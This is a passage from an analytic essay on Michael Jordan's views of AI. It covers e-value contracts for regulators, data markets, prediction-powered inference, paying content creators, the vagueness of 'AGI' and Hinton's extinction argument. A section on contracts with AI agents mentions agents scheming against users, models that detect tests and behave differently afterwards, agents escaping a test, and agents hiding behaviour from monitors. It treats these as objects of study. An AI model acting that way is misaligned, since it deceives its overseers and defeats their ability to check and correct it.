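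C × average(E) − C ≤ C × 1 − C = 0.

The 5% trial becomes an e-value if a pass counts as 20 and a failure as 0, because 0.05 × 20 = 1. A pass then lets the company make up to $200 million. A company with a useless drug expects to make 0.05 × $200 million − $10 million = $0, while one with an effective drug expects to make 0.8 × $200 million − $10 million = $150 million.

A company whose drug could earn $1 billion will find a $200 million cap too low. It can choose a stricter test, one that a useless drug passes only 1% of the time, so that a pass counts as 100 and the cap rises to $1 billion. If a drug for a rare disease could earn only $50 million, its maker can choose a test that a useless drug passes 20% of the time. In each case the company does best by choosing a test that useless drugs pass at a rate equal to the trial's cost divided by the value of the market. The regulator doesn't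 need to know how large the market is, because the company uses its own knowledge of the market to pick the test.

Bates and colleagues prove that makers of useless products can expect no profit from a menu of contracts if and only if every payoff on it is the trial cost times an e-value. They also prove that these are exactly the menus that give the best worst-case outcome to a regulator who doesn't know how many products are useless. If nearly every applicant has a useless product, any menu that attracts them does harm, while a menu that keeps them out does none. But a regulator who approved nothing would get the same worst-case outcome, so a further result matters more in practice. If the public benefit rises in proportion to the permitted profit, the best menu offers every e-value, because that gives makers of good products the widest choice of contracts.

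They then compared this standard with simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules, assuming trials cost $50 million. If the agency requires two successful trials, a useless drug is approved 0.0625% of the time. A company testing a useless drug that would be worth $10 billion if approved loses $44 million on average, and it profits only if the drug would be worth around $100 billion. If one success out of two trials is enough, a useless drug is approved almost 5% of the time, and the company with the $10 billion drug gains $444 million on average. The agency doesn't normally accept one success out of two, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one trial succeeded and one failed.

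The calculation leaves out lawsuits, insurers' refusal to pay for a doubtful drug, and damage to the company's reputation, which all discourage cheating. The economist Aleksey Tetenov, whose 2016 paper had already tied the standard of evidence to the cost of a trial, concluded that for an average drug even a 15% error rate would deter cheats. The FDA has no power to cap profits, so it could not adopt the contract without a new law.

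A larger difficulty is that the company in the model knows whether its drug works, which real companies seldom do. A firm that wrongly believes in its drug will enter under any contract, and the e-value then protects the public only as well as an ordinary test of the same strictness.

This model is less open to the common complaint that economic models assume the designer knows what everyone wants. Bates and colleagues show that a company that dislikes risk will avoid a bet with no expected profit even more firmly, though some such companies with good drugs may stay out as well. Their proof does not cover companies that like risk, such as a firm close to bankruptcy, whose owners may accept a bet that loses money on average because their creditors bear most of the loss.

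*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, October 2026) extended the contract to trials in which evidence builds up over time and the company may stop whenever it likes. It uses a running e-value, which for a useless product has at most a 1/a chance of ever reaching a level a. A regulator could therefore promise the company $50 million when the e-value first reaches 10 and another $250 million when it first reaches 50. On a useless product, each promise costs at most $5 million on average, so together they cost no more than the $10 million the company paid to enter. A company with a good drug could start selling early, and it would gain nothing by stopping at a lucky moment.

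### Markets for personal data

Platforms sell personal data to buyers whom users never meet. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) models this trade with a user, several platforms and a buyer. Its running example of a platform is Mastercard, which sells information about its cardholders' transactions, and the buyer might be an advertiser.

Each platform first decides whether to offer its service and how much noise, or random error, to add to the data it sells. The user then chooses which platforms to join, the platforms set their prices, and the buyer accepts or declines each offer. If a cardholder spends €3,000 a year on travel, the platform might add noise and sell the figure as €2,600 or €3,500. More noise protects the user better but makes the data less valuable.

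In the model's units, each service is worth ½ to the user, who loses α times whatever the buyer learns, where α is how much the user cares about privacy. If there is one platform and its data are exactly what the buyer wants, the buyer learns 1/(2 + s), where s is the amount of noise the platform adds. If α = 3 and there is no noise, the user's net benefit is ½ − 3 × ½ = −1, so the user stays away. With s = 4, it is ½ − 3 × 1/6 = 0, and the user is just willing to join. The platform has no reason to add more noise, which would only lower the price of the data.

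A second platform doesn't help the user. If both platforms sell the same kind of data, each adds noise of 3 and the buyer learns 1/3 in total. The user gains 1 from the two services and loses 3 × 1/3 = 1, so the net benefit is still 0. If the user had anything left over, either platform could cut its noise slightly, charge the buyer more and still keep the user. The buyer gains because the two sets of data overlap, so neither platform can charge for more than its data add to the other's. If the buyer values the information at its full 1/3, it pays 4/15 and keeps 1/15.

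Fallah and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of platforms, provided that users care enough about privacy and the buyer's valuation of the data is either high or low enough. Which rules are best for users depends on whether platforms can survive without selling data. Low-cost platforms can, because their service already pays for itself, but high-cost platforms, typically smaller companies, can't. If every platform is low-cost, a ban on selling data is best for users, who keep all the services and lose no privacy. If some are high-cost and buyers pay well, a ban drives those platforms out, and users are better off with a required minimum of noise.

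The figures in the table are illustrative and follow from their formulas, with α set to 3 and the required noise to 18. One platform has low costs, and the other has costs of 0.52 and needs some income from data.

| Rule | Platforms that stay | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both | 0 |
| Nobody may sell data | The low-cost one | 0.50 |
| Both must add the minimum noise | Both | 0.71 |
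| The low-cost one may not sell, and the other must add the minimum noise | Both | 0.85 |

The last rule resembles a policy of strict limits on large companies and lighter limits on small ones. There is some evidence that privacy law drives companies out of the market. Fallah and colleagues cite a study by Janssen and colleagues, which found that the number of new apps fell by half after the European Union's data protection regulation took effect.

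The objection about known preferences does apply to this model. Everyone in it knows α, and a single user represents a whole group. If users differ, a platform that adds just enough noise to attract those who care more about privacy leaves the others with some surplus, so the zero in the first row is a worst case. The regulator must also know which platforms have high costs. Every platform would claim to have them, which is the kind of information asymmetry Jordan warns about.

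The model also has a fixed set of potential platforms, so it can't show one of them growing until it dominates the rest. Yet Jordan himself gives a reason to expect that. He writes that a platform that attracts more users collects more data, which it can use to improve its service and attract still more users, and that a competitor who starts later may never catch up. He expects new roles such as auditors, brokers and insurers to give regulators places to step in, but he doesn't say what would stop one company from taking over several of those roles.

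### Correcting a machine's predictions

Suppose a health service wants to know what share of 10,000 scans show a certain condition. A program reads them all and reports 70%. Specialists and the program then both read another 500 scans, drawn at random from the same source. The program reports the condition in 38 scans where the specialists find none, and misses it in 8 where they find it. In this sample, the program overstates the share by (38 − 8)/500 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points.

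Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed with Jordan, subtracts that error:

corrected estimate = average prediction on the unlabelled cases − average error on the labelled cases = 0.70 − 0.06 = 0.64.

The margin of error is 1.96 × √(s²/n + v²/N), where s is the standard deviation of the program's errors on the n labelled cases and v is the standard deviation of its predictions on the N unlabelled ones. Here s is about 0.3 and v is about 0.46, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.09/500 + 0.21/10,000), or about 0.03.

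If the health service had trusted the program alone, it would have reported a wrong estimate of 0.70 with a margin of only 0.01. If it had used only the 500 specialist readings, its margin would have been about 0.04. Specialists would have had to read more than 1,100 scans to reach a margin of 0.03 without the program.

The method makes no assumption about how the program works, so the program can be a neural network that nobody understands. A bad program only makes the margin wider. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians have long used the same correction for averages. Their own work extends it to many other quantities and to predictions from any program.

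They tried it on the phosphorylation question, where AlphaFold's predictions had given the wrong answer. The team had 10,803 data points with known answers. In each of 100 trials, they kept the answers for a small random sample, hid the rest and compared the methods. Without correction, the predictions greatly overstated the association between phosphorylation and a protein's structural fluctuations. With the correction, the team needed 316 labelled points to show that an association existed, compared with 799 when they didn't use the predictions.

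The reduction in labelled data varied by problem. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labelled images instead of 449, while a question about health insurance took 5,569 labelled records instead of 6,653. In every application, treating the predictions as facts gave a confidence interval that missed the true value.

The guarantee holds only if the labelled cases resemble the unlabelled ones. If the 500 scans had all come from one teaching hospital, the correction would fit that hospital but not necessarily others. The method can handle some differences between the two groups if they are known. It also needs a reasonable number of labels. *PPI++* (2023) improved the method by using the data to set how much weight the predictions get, so that poor ones do less damage. *No Free Lunch* (2025) tested that version on the AlphaFold data with fewer than 50 labelled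 points. Using the same points to choose the weight and make the estimate gave intervals that were narrower than the classical ones but missed the true value too often. Splitting the points between the two tasks fixed this.

Prediction-powered inference partly addresses Jordan's complaint that language models have no error bars. It puts a justified error bar on an average over many cases, such as the estimate that about 64% of the scans show the condition. It doesn't identify which scans do, so a patient can't use it to judge how far to trust a chatbot's answer about her own scan.

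Jordan also sees an economic use for error correction. A company that supplies a model might slant its answers to suit its own aims. It has less reason to do so if it knows that customers will check the model against their own measurements, because the slant will show up as an error and the customers will subtract it. This works only for the questions customers check. A supplier who can guess which ones those are can answer them honestly and slant the rest.

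### Paying the people who supply the material

Jordan's working example of a designed market is United Masters, a music company. He sits on its board and advised on the design. According to Jordan, ordinary streaming gives musicians little bargaining power, because the platform collects the subscription and advertising money and has only a weak incentive to pass it on. The platform even has an incentive to replace musicians with generated music.

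United Masters adds brands to the market. When a company needs a song for an advertisement, a recommendation program suggests one that suits the company's image and customers, and the company pays the artist at that moment. The system measures how listeners respond. Other brands can see the response, so those that want the same audience have a reason to approach the artist. Jordan writes that United Masters has signed more than 1.5 million musicians and that the NBA, Bose and State Farm use their music. He describes United Masters as an AI system that has created jobs.

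These are a board member's figures, and the number of musicians who sign up doesn't show how many earn a living. If brands spent $150 million a year on the members' songs, the average would be $100 per member, and a few successful artists would probably take most of the money. The best test of Jordan's claim would be to compare the median member's income from brands with what similar musicians earn elsewhere.

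Independent evidence supports his complaint about streaming. In 2022 the Competition and Markets Authority, a British regulator, estimated that 12 million streams a year in the UK would earn an artist about £12,000, and that fewer than 1% of artists reached that many streams. But this is partly because so many people release music and listeners want to hear only a few of them. Payments from brands would not change that, and a brand can use a music generator as easily as a streaming platform can.

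Most of the people whose work goes into a language model have no such market. Jordan describes the old arrangement as an unwritten contract in which search engines used people's pages for free and sent them readers in return. A chatbot also uses the pages, but it answers the question itself, so the reader doesn't need to visit them. In his conversation with Schrepel, Jordan used Wikipedia as his example, explaining how AI summaries have weakened the incentive to write it. Its editors are volunteers, and many began as readers who noticed a mistake. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human visits had fallen by about 8% in a year, and blamed AI summaries and social media. It warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors.

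If the volunteers stop writing, the models lose a source of new material, so the companies that build them also have an interest in a solution. Jordan wants a market in which value flows back to contributors, but it is hard to see how to price a contribution. Training mixes the sources together, so nobody can say how much of an answer came from a particular article. A fund of $5 billion a year, shared equally among a billion people who have written something online, would pay each of them $5 a year, too little to persuade anyone to write encyclopaedia articles. The same money would make a great difference to a few hundred thousand regular editors, but paying them could change who volunteers and why, and would give people a reason to pad articles.

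So far AI companies have paid for content in other ways. Publishers have negotiated bulk licences with them, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. The lawyers based that sum on how the company had obtained the books, not on how much each book had improved the model. None of the designs in Jordan's papers has yet run at the scale of a language model with hundreds of millions of users, and Jordan doesn't claim otherwise. He writes that AI has no equivalent of the equations on which electrical engineers built their field, and that "we are winging it".

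### Contracts with AI agents

All of these designs deal with parties who have private information and aims that others may not share. An AI agent that pursues goals its makers never intended seems to fit that description. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) treats AI agents' scheming against their users as a case of what economists call agency loss, the loss from delegating to someone with different aims.

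The drug contract deters cheating for reasons that may not hold for an AI agent. The company stakes its own $10 million, it wants a profit that the regulator can cap, and it can't forge the trial. An AI agent has no money of its own to lose. If nobody knows what it wants, the regulator can't know what payment or penalty would change its behaviour. And if it can tell when it is being tested, as Bengio says frontier models already can, it can produce good evidence and behave differently afterwards. An agent can also act outside the menu of options, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from a test.

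Some economists have begun to work on a version with weaker assumptions. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) studies a designer who doesn't know what the agents want or what they can do, and whose agents act for themselves instead of only reporting information. The designer still has to commit to rewards for particular actions, so somebody must be able to see what the agents did and control something they value. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) examines another assumption, that both sides share the same picture of how the world works. If they don't, the agent may turn down a contract that looks generous to the person who wrote it. The proposed method learns which picture the agent has, but only from a list of possibilities drawn up beforehand.

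*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) calls a complete contract, one that covers every situation, practically infeasible for AI systems because real tasks have too many possible outcomes for a designer to list and reward each one. Contracts between people have the same gaps, but courts, customs and the wish to be hired again fill many of them. It is uncertain how far these would restrain a machine.

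Error correction could help people watch over agents. If an automated monitor checks a million records of agents' work for suspicious behaviour, experts can examine 500 of those records and use their findings to correct the monitor's count, just as the specialists corrected the program that read scans. This works for common faults. But if an agent does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks, the 500 records will almost certainly contain no example, and finding none would still be consistent with a rate as high as 0.6%, six hundred times the true rate. The method would fail entirely if an agent hid its behaviour from both the monitor and the experts.

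The contracts apply more directly to the companies that build and sell AI, since a company has money to lose and wants profit. According to Chugg and colleagues, Velasevic and colleagues have used tests of this kind to write contracts that protect customers when a provider secretly replaces its model with a cheaper one. A regulator could in principle let a company earn more from a model as evidence of the model's safety grows.

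The zero-profit rule would then discourage a company that knew its model was dangerous, but not one that sincerely and wrongly believed its model was safe. It also limits the average profit from a bad product, not the harm it can do. A 1% test still lets through one in a hundred bad drugs, but doctors can withdraw them later. If Hinton is right about what a superhuman system could do, nobody could count on withdrawing a bad one.

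## AGI as a word: his charges of vagueness, salesmanship and harm

In the drug contract, a company knows more about its product than the regulator does and can earn money if the drug is approved. Jordan thinks AI companies are in a similar position when they describe their products to investors, governments and students. He objects above all to the word "AGI", saying that nobody knows what it means, that companies use it to raise money, and that it discourages young people.

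### From "AI" to "superintelligence"

In 2021 Jordan complained that the name did not fit the machines. Pretz (2021), in *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says*, reported his view that computers matched people at low-level pattern recognition but only imitated human thinking. He said in the same interview that people talked as though intelligent thought inside computers were competing with them, and "we don't have that". In the Delphina podcast *AI at Planetary Scale* (2023), he said that the name also often misrepresents the goal, which is to extend human intelligence more than to replace it.

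By May 2026 he was complaining instead that the word distorted research and business plans. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that language models had in some ways solved the old AI problem, if that means only the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He said "AI" had come back as a buzzword when programs began to produce fluent language, and then "AI wasn't enough", so companies turned to "AGI", which he called "a PR term". In late September he told Cerf that "superintelligence" was the next step in the same escalation. Better machines have to some extent refuted his 2021 complaint, but they can't refute one about the effects of a word.

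He is right about the order in which companies adopted these words, but the companies did not invent them. The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel spread the term in the 2000s, when few investors cared. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was already warning of human extinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as the British magazine Prospect notes.

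HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?* quotes Jordan as saying that people would be having "a much more sober conversation" if they had stuck with the term "machine learning". His favourite example is Amazon, which he visited around 2000. Its programs predicted, for instance, whether a ship would be late crossing the Indian Ocean, and nobody needed to ask whether they understood logistics. But those programs didn't hold conversations as ChatGPT does, and people would probably have wondered whether ChatGPT was intelligent even if it had been called machine learning.

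The programmer Simon Willison drew the opposite conclusion about names. In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024), he accepted "AI" for existing software and proposed keeping "AGI" for the machines in films. He considered the vagueness of "AGI" an advantage, because "ChatGPT isn't AGI" was easy to say and he doubted that anyone would dispute it. By September 2026, people were disputing whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

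### Attempts at a definition

Jordan told Machine Learning Street Talk that researchers "don't have a clue" what understanding or intelligence means, and that they can build good systems without knowing. Prospect argues that people usually define AGI as the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as an average person but, when asked, say that this excludes empathy. It concludes that the term covers whichever human abilities are measurable, technically feasible and commercially useful.

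Several people have nonetheless written definitions that others can apply. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023 Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI levels. A "competent" AGI is at least as good as the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and AGIs at higher levels outperform 90%, 99% or all skilled adults. They rated that year's ChatGPT "emerging", the lowest level.

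In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues took a well-educated adult as their standard for AGI and divided human thinking into ten abilities, worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%. GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories, because it did not retain what it learned from one conversation to the next.

Forecasters need definitions precise enough to settle a bet. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, requires a machine that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The prediction site Metaculus, in its question on the first general AI system, requires among other things that the machine can assemble a model car from its parts.

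GPT-6 Astra is hard to classify under any of these definitions. OpenAI said in September 2026 that Astra had saturated the ARC-AGI-3 games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had measured one near-perfect score and one much lower, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. One of its founders, François Chollet, had written in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard a perfect score on one test is not enough, since somebody may still devise other such tasks. The table applies the other definitions to Astra. The judgements in the right-hand column are based on published results and are not official.

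| Definition | Requirement | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Probably not, since much paid work is physical and long tasks still need human help |
| Google DeepMind's "competent" level | Matches the median skilled adult at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Arguably yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matches a well-educated adult in all ten abilities | Only if it can store lasting memories, as GPT-5 could not |
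| Forecasting Research Institute | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | Assembles a model car, among other things | No |

The answers differ because the definitions differ on whether physical work counts, whether the comparison is with average people or experts, and how many fields a machine may fail in. Each of those is a clear question. Jordan's charge of vagueness is fair when someone says "AGI" and leaves all three open, but it doesn't apply to someone who names a definition and sticks to it.

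The confusion he complains about is real, though. In July 2026 Metaculus forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the model-car machine in October 2032. The first mainly has to pass a few academic and conversational tests and learn an old video game. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, assuming that AGI arrives this century, said 2050. Some of these forecasters are surely more optimistic than others, but much of the gap comes from the definitions. A reader who sees "AGI by 2028" and "AGI by 2050" in two headlines will take all of it for a disagreement about the speed of progress.

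### Who gains from the word

At the Paris conference that HEC Paris describes, Jordan said the dream of a superintelligence that figures everything out would first make a lot of money for the companies "marketing this dream". He told Cerf that the dream would be just as useful to them after they went public. Listed companies must explain their results to shareholders every quarter, and he imagined an executive saying that the company had missed its target because it was saving humanity. He called this "a ready-made excuse". Many others suspect the same motive. Fortune (2026) reports that sceptics see the industry's talk of danger as a way to make its products seem all-powerful.

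Some evidence supports the charge about fundraising. In September 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in an essay that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and nine days later the company announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. (HEC Paris reports this as a prediction of AGI, which shows how easily people swap the two words.) The negotiations had started before he published the essay, so the timing is only suggestive. In December 2024 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a precise but purely financial definition of AGI, under which it would be achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

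Two of the men Jordan criticises have also objected to the word. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that he disliked "AGI" because it was imprecise and had attracted hype. He preferred "powerful AI", meaning roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Altman said in August 2025 that "AGI" was not a very useful term. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has had trouble raising money since, so their sales pitch doesn't depend on the word.

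Jordan's point about missed targets is a prediction. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed its shares when he spoke, and he gave no example of a company that had used the excuse.

Even a proven motive would not settle whether a claim is true. A drug company profits from approval, but its drug may still work. A motive does affect how much weight a listener should give the claim. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a laboratory has found a real danger. If the laboratory would announce a danger 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't, an announcement should raise the listener's estimate to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. If it would announce one 80% of the time in either case, because fear helps its sales, the estimate should stay at 30%. The charge of salesmanship can therefore give the listener reason to disregard the announcement, but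 Jordan needs arguments about the danger itself to push the estimate below 30%.

The discount should be largest when a warning suits the company that gives it. Willison (2026) describes such a case from July 2026, when Anthropic did not sign an open letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer for each use. Amodei instead warned about models that people could misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", the practice of training a cheaper model on a better one's answers. He also said Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models. These models could take customers from Anthropic, so his warning about them deserves more checking than most, but it may still be correct.

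### Coxon and the signatories

Jordan extends the charge from companies to the staff who resign. He told Cerf that many of the young people who discuss extinction at these companies "aren't really engineers", come from philosophy or the humanities, and have never built products with discipline. He said that when they resign they attract attention, feel virtuous and claim to be giving up money, "but in reality, they already have their stock options".

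Jordan's description is mostly wrong about Jacob Coxon, the mathematician whose resignation had prompted the question. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that staff there must stay for six before they own any of their shares, so he left with none. He still owns shares in OpenAI, where he worked before, and a sceptic could say that he gains if people come to believe that AI is immensely powerful. But *Fortune* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, which shareholders would be unlikely to welcome. Jordan's description better fits earlier researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, since Mills notes that they had presumably received their shares by then.

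Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within a day or so, and more than 150 million by the time Forlini (2026) complained that such warnings leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. It's hard to tell whether he expected that much attention, but some of what he told Mills would have been odd in a performance. He called the word "doom" kind of silly, said that people at the laboratories were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. This is milder than his post, which said that neither company was "acting responsibly", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

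By the logic of Jordan's own drug contract, a person's willingness to lose money is better evidence of what the person believes than what the person says. Coxon gave up shares that he would have owned two months later, which is good evidence that he meant what he said but not evidence about whether he was right.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, in case it became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, which reprints the text, lists among them OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's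 Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Jordan's description of the people who hold this view as naive 25-year-olds from the humanities doesn't fit the people who ran these research programmes. He told Cerf that such appeals are theatre, but that charge is about the signatories' sincerity and doesn't make his description of them accurate.

The statement is weaker evidence than it seems from the names on it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, so their employees risked very little by signing, and most did not sign. According to a count that thezvi reprints, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. The staff numbers include sales and office staff, so the share among researchers was probably higher. The signatories also disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI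 wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", while his colleague Dean Ball said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary.

The statement contains neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". The signatories wrote that companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI systems' abilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control the systems. How close the companies are is debatable, and Anthropic publishes a rough measure of it. Jordan's charge of vagueness does not apply to a worry stated this way.

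Jordan has interests of his own, though they are small compared with a founder's. He holds a research chair, advises United Masters and sits on the scientific board of the institute that organised the Paris conference. His field would benefit if governments and companies moved money from giant language models to the combination of economics and statistics that he recommends. He has also staked his reputation on this position since 2018. These interests don't make his arguments wrong, and he should not treat the interests of the people he criticises as proof that they are wrong.

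### The open-weight forecast

Jordan told Cerf that the laboratories have no clear idea of their business model. He said a personal assistant that manages the shopping would annoy many people and would not justify the spending. He thinks companies want AI but would rather run it themselves than pay OpenAI or Anthropic, and that Chinese open-weight models now let them do so. He was "almost certain" that companies would come to see this as workable and that the market would then move. He thinks the two laboratories could collapse without bringing down the economy.

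Their revenue was rising when he said this. OpenAI's annualised revenue, its current rate of sales projected over a year, passed $20 billion in 2025. Reports in August 2026 put it above $40 billion, and Axios reported on 29 September that it was near $70 billion. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the jump is steep enough to treat with caution. Reuters, also citing a source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. The share of American firms telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Customers clearly want what the laboratories sell, which counts against Jordan's doubts about the business model.

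It is weaker evidence against the forecast, which has no date. McKinsey found in August that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%. Companies that spend heavily on AI without seeing an effect on profit have good reason to look for something cheaper.

Open-weight models are cheaper but not yet as good. In late September, the best of them scored about 46 on an ability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the model's developer, Xiaomi, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The difference may not matter to a firm that wants a program to sort invoices, but it probably will to one that wants a program to write its software.

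The direct evidence on switching is older and mixed. In July 2025 Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that open models' share of companies' AI workloads had fallen from 19% to 13% in six months. OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, reported that open-weight models made up about a third of its traffic by late 2025. Its users choose a model for each task and can switch in a minute. Large companies switch more slowly because they have security reviews and contracts, and some worry about using Chinese software. Jordan's forecast assumes that large companies will come to behave more like OpenRouter's users.

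### Discouraged students

The harm to young people bothers Jordan most. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that well-known figures in the field tell 20- and 25-year-olds either that the work is too dangerous for them to do or that superintelligence will soon leave them nothing to do. He called this "so demoralizing". He said many students want to build things that help their families and see few examples of people who have done so.

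He gave no figures, and the available ones don't isolate the cause he has in mind. In a Computing Research Association survey of North American computing departments in autumn 2025, 62% reported that undergraduate enrolment had fallen. This fits Jordan's claim, but two years of headlines about programmers who can't find a first job could also explain it. In a Harvard poll that same autumn, 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. Jordan himself told Berkeley's graduates in May 2026 that many jobs would vanish, including programming jobs, so a forecast he shares could also discourage students from studying computer science.

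To test his claim, a researcher would have to separate fear of extinction from fear of unemployment. For example, the researcher could show some students an extinction warning and others a report on the job market, then ask both groups what they plan to study.

The warnings have also led some people to work on AI safety, an effect Jordan doesn't mention. Forbes reported in 2025 that a few students had left Harvard and MIT because they feared what AGI would do, and that some of them had gone to work on AI safety. One of the Google DeepMind employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that he had dedicated his career to the subject because highly capable AI could go "very well or very badly for humanity". Nobody seems to have counted how many young people the warnings put off and how many they attracted.

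## Superintelligence and extinction: his reasons for dismissal, tested

Whether the warnings justify their effect on students depends largely on how likely the danger is. Jordan thinks it is remote. He has given his reasons mostly in interviews, where he has compared superintelligence to science fiction since at least 2014.

### What he said and when

On 3 October 2014 the journalist Lee Gomes asked Jordan about people who believe in the singularity, a predicted moment when machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee the result. Jordan said that luckily he never ran into such people, because he lived in "an intellectual shell of engineers and mathematicians". If he did meet one, he would be "entertained just like when I read science fiction". When Gomes pressed him for an academic opinion, he said the subject was partly philosophy and partly literature, and that the people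 who discussed it did not produce algorithmic ideas. He later objected to how the interview presented him, but its title was about big data, and he has since said similar things about superintelligence.

The remark about algorithms has not held up well, because people who worried about powerful machines produced an algorithm that the whole industry now uses. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, published a way to train a system on people's comparisons of its behaviour when its goal is hard to write as a formula. Developers later used this method to turn language models into chatbots.

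CGTN's *Expert*, the Chinese broadcaster's short summary of an interview from July 2023, reports that Jordan dismissed the idea of smart machines killing all humans as science fiction. The wording is the broadcaster's, so it is hard to tell how strongly he put it. In Paris in February 2025, he denounced as "nonsense" the promise that a super AGI would save humanity, but he could have rejected that promise while taking the threat seriously. When Cerf told him in late September 2026 that he had been calling the concept absurd for years, he answered, "Not absurd, but let's say it's a science-fiction term."

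By then he no longer found the subject entertaining, because it had become what he called the dominant discourse. In 2014 he had never met a believer, but now the believers included Hinton, with whom he had written a paper. He also described Hinton's argument to Cerf and claimed that every step in it fails.

### Hinton's argument and Jordan's version of it

In Jordan's version, Hinton believes scientists have worked out how the brain works and can reproduce it in silicon. They could then make as many copies as they liked and combine what the copies learn, which would lead to a kind of exponential growth and, eventually, superintelligence. Jordan said none of these steps is credible.

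Hinton's own argument starts from the opposite idea, that digital systems may already have a better way of learning than the brain. In interviews after he left Google in May 2023, he said this was a recent suspicion, and that for decades he had expected computer models to improve as they became more like the brain. A large language model at the time had at most about a trillion connections, against roughly 100 trillion in a brain, yet it held far more factual knowledge than any one person. He told the BBC that this was a very different kind of intelligence from ours, with the great advantage that many copies could learn separately and share the results at once, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learnt.

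People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths from one brain to another, because no two brains have the same wiring and the strengths from one would be useless in another. They have to pass on knowledge by talking. Hinton has put the content of a sentence at about 100 bits. One update to a model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, carries up to 16 trillion bits.

Hinton's argument does not rely on the first step in Jordan's version of it. Jordan told Gomes in 2014 that it would take "decades or even hundreds of years" to understand the deep principles of the brain. He may well be right, but Hinton could agree and keep his argument. Jordan gave that argument some support in the same interview, when he said that backpropagation succeeded by moving away from imitation of the brain. Jordan's version makes the argument easier to reject, although it has some basis, since Hinton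 spent much of his career trying to find out how the brain learns, and he thinks that language models understand in something like the way people do.

Jordan could have made a better objection. A language model reads far more text than a person could in thousands of years, while a child learns to talk from a few years of conversation. By that measure the brain's way of learning is better, so Hinton's comparison of connections with facts doesn't show that the machine's method is superior. But the objection doesn't remove the machines' advantage in sharing what they learn.

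The second step also needs rewording. Nobody has reproduced a brain in silicon, but the argument only requires machines that match people at the abilities that matter, however they do it. Machines already match people on many kinds of abstract problem, but not yet at physical work or at deciding what is worth doing.

### Copies that learn together

The third step, copying a network and combining what the copies learn, is ordinary engineering. Suppose three copies of a network each have a weight of 2.0 and are trained on different examples. Training would change the weight by +0.3 in the first copy, −0.1 in the second and +0.4 in the third. The computers average these changes to +0.2, and every copy's weight moves to 2.2. Each copy now reflects the examples used to train the other two. Developers train large models this way on thousands of processors at once.

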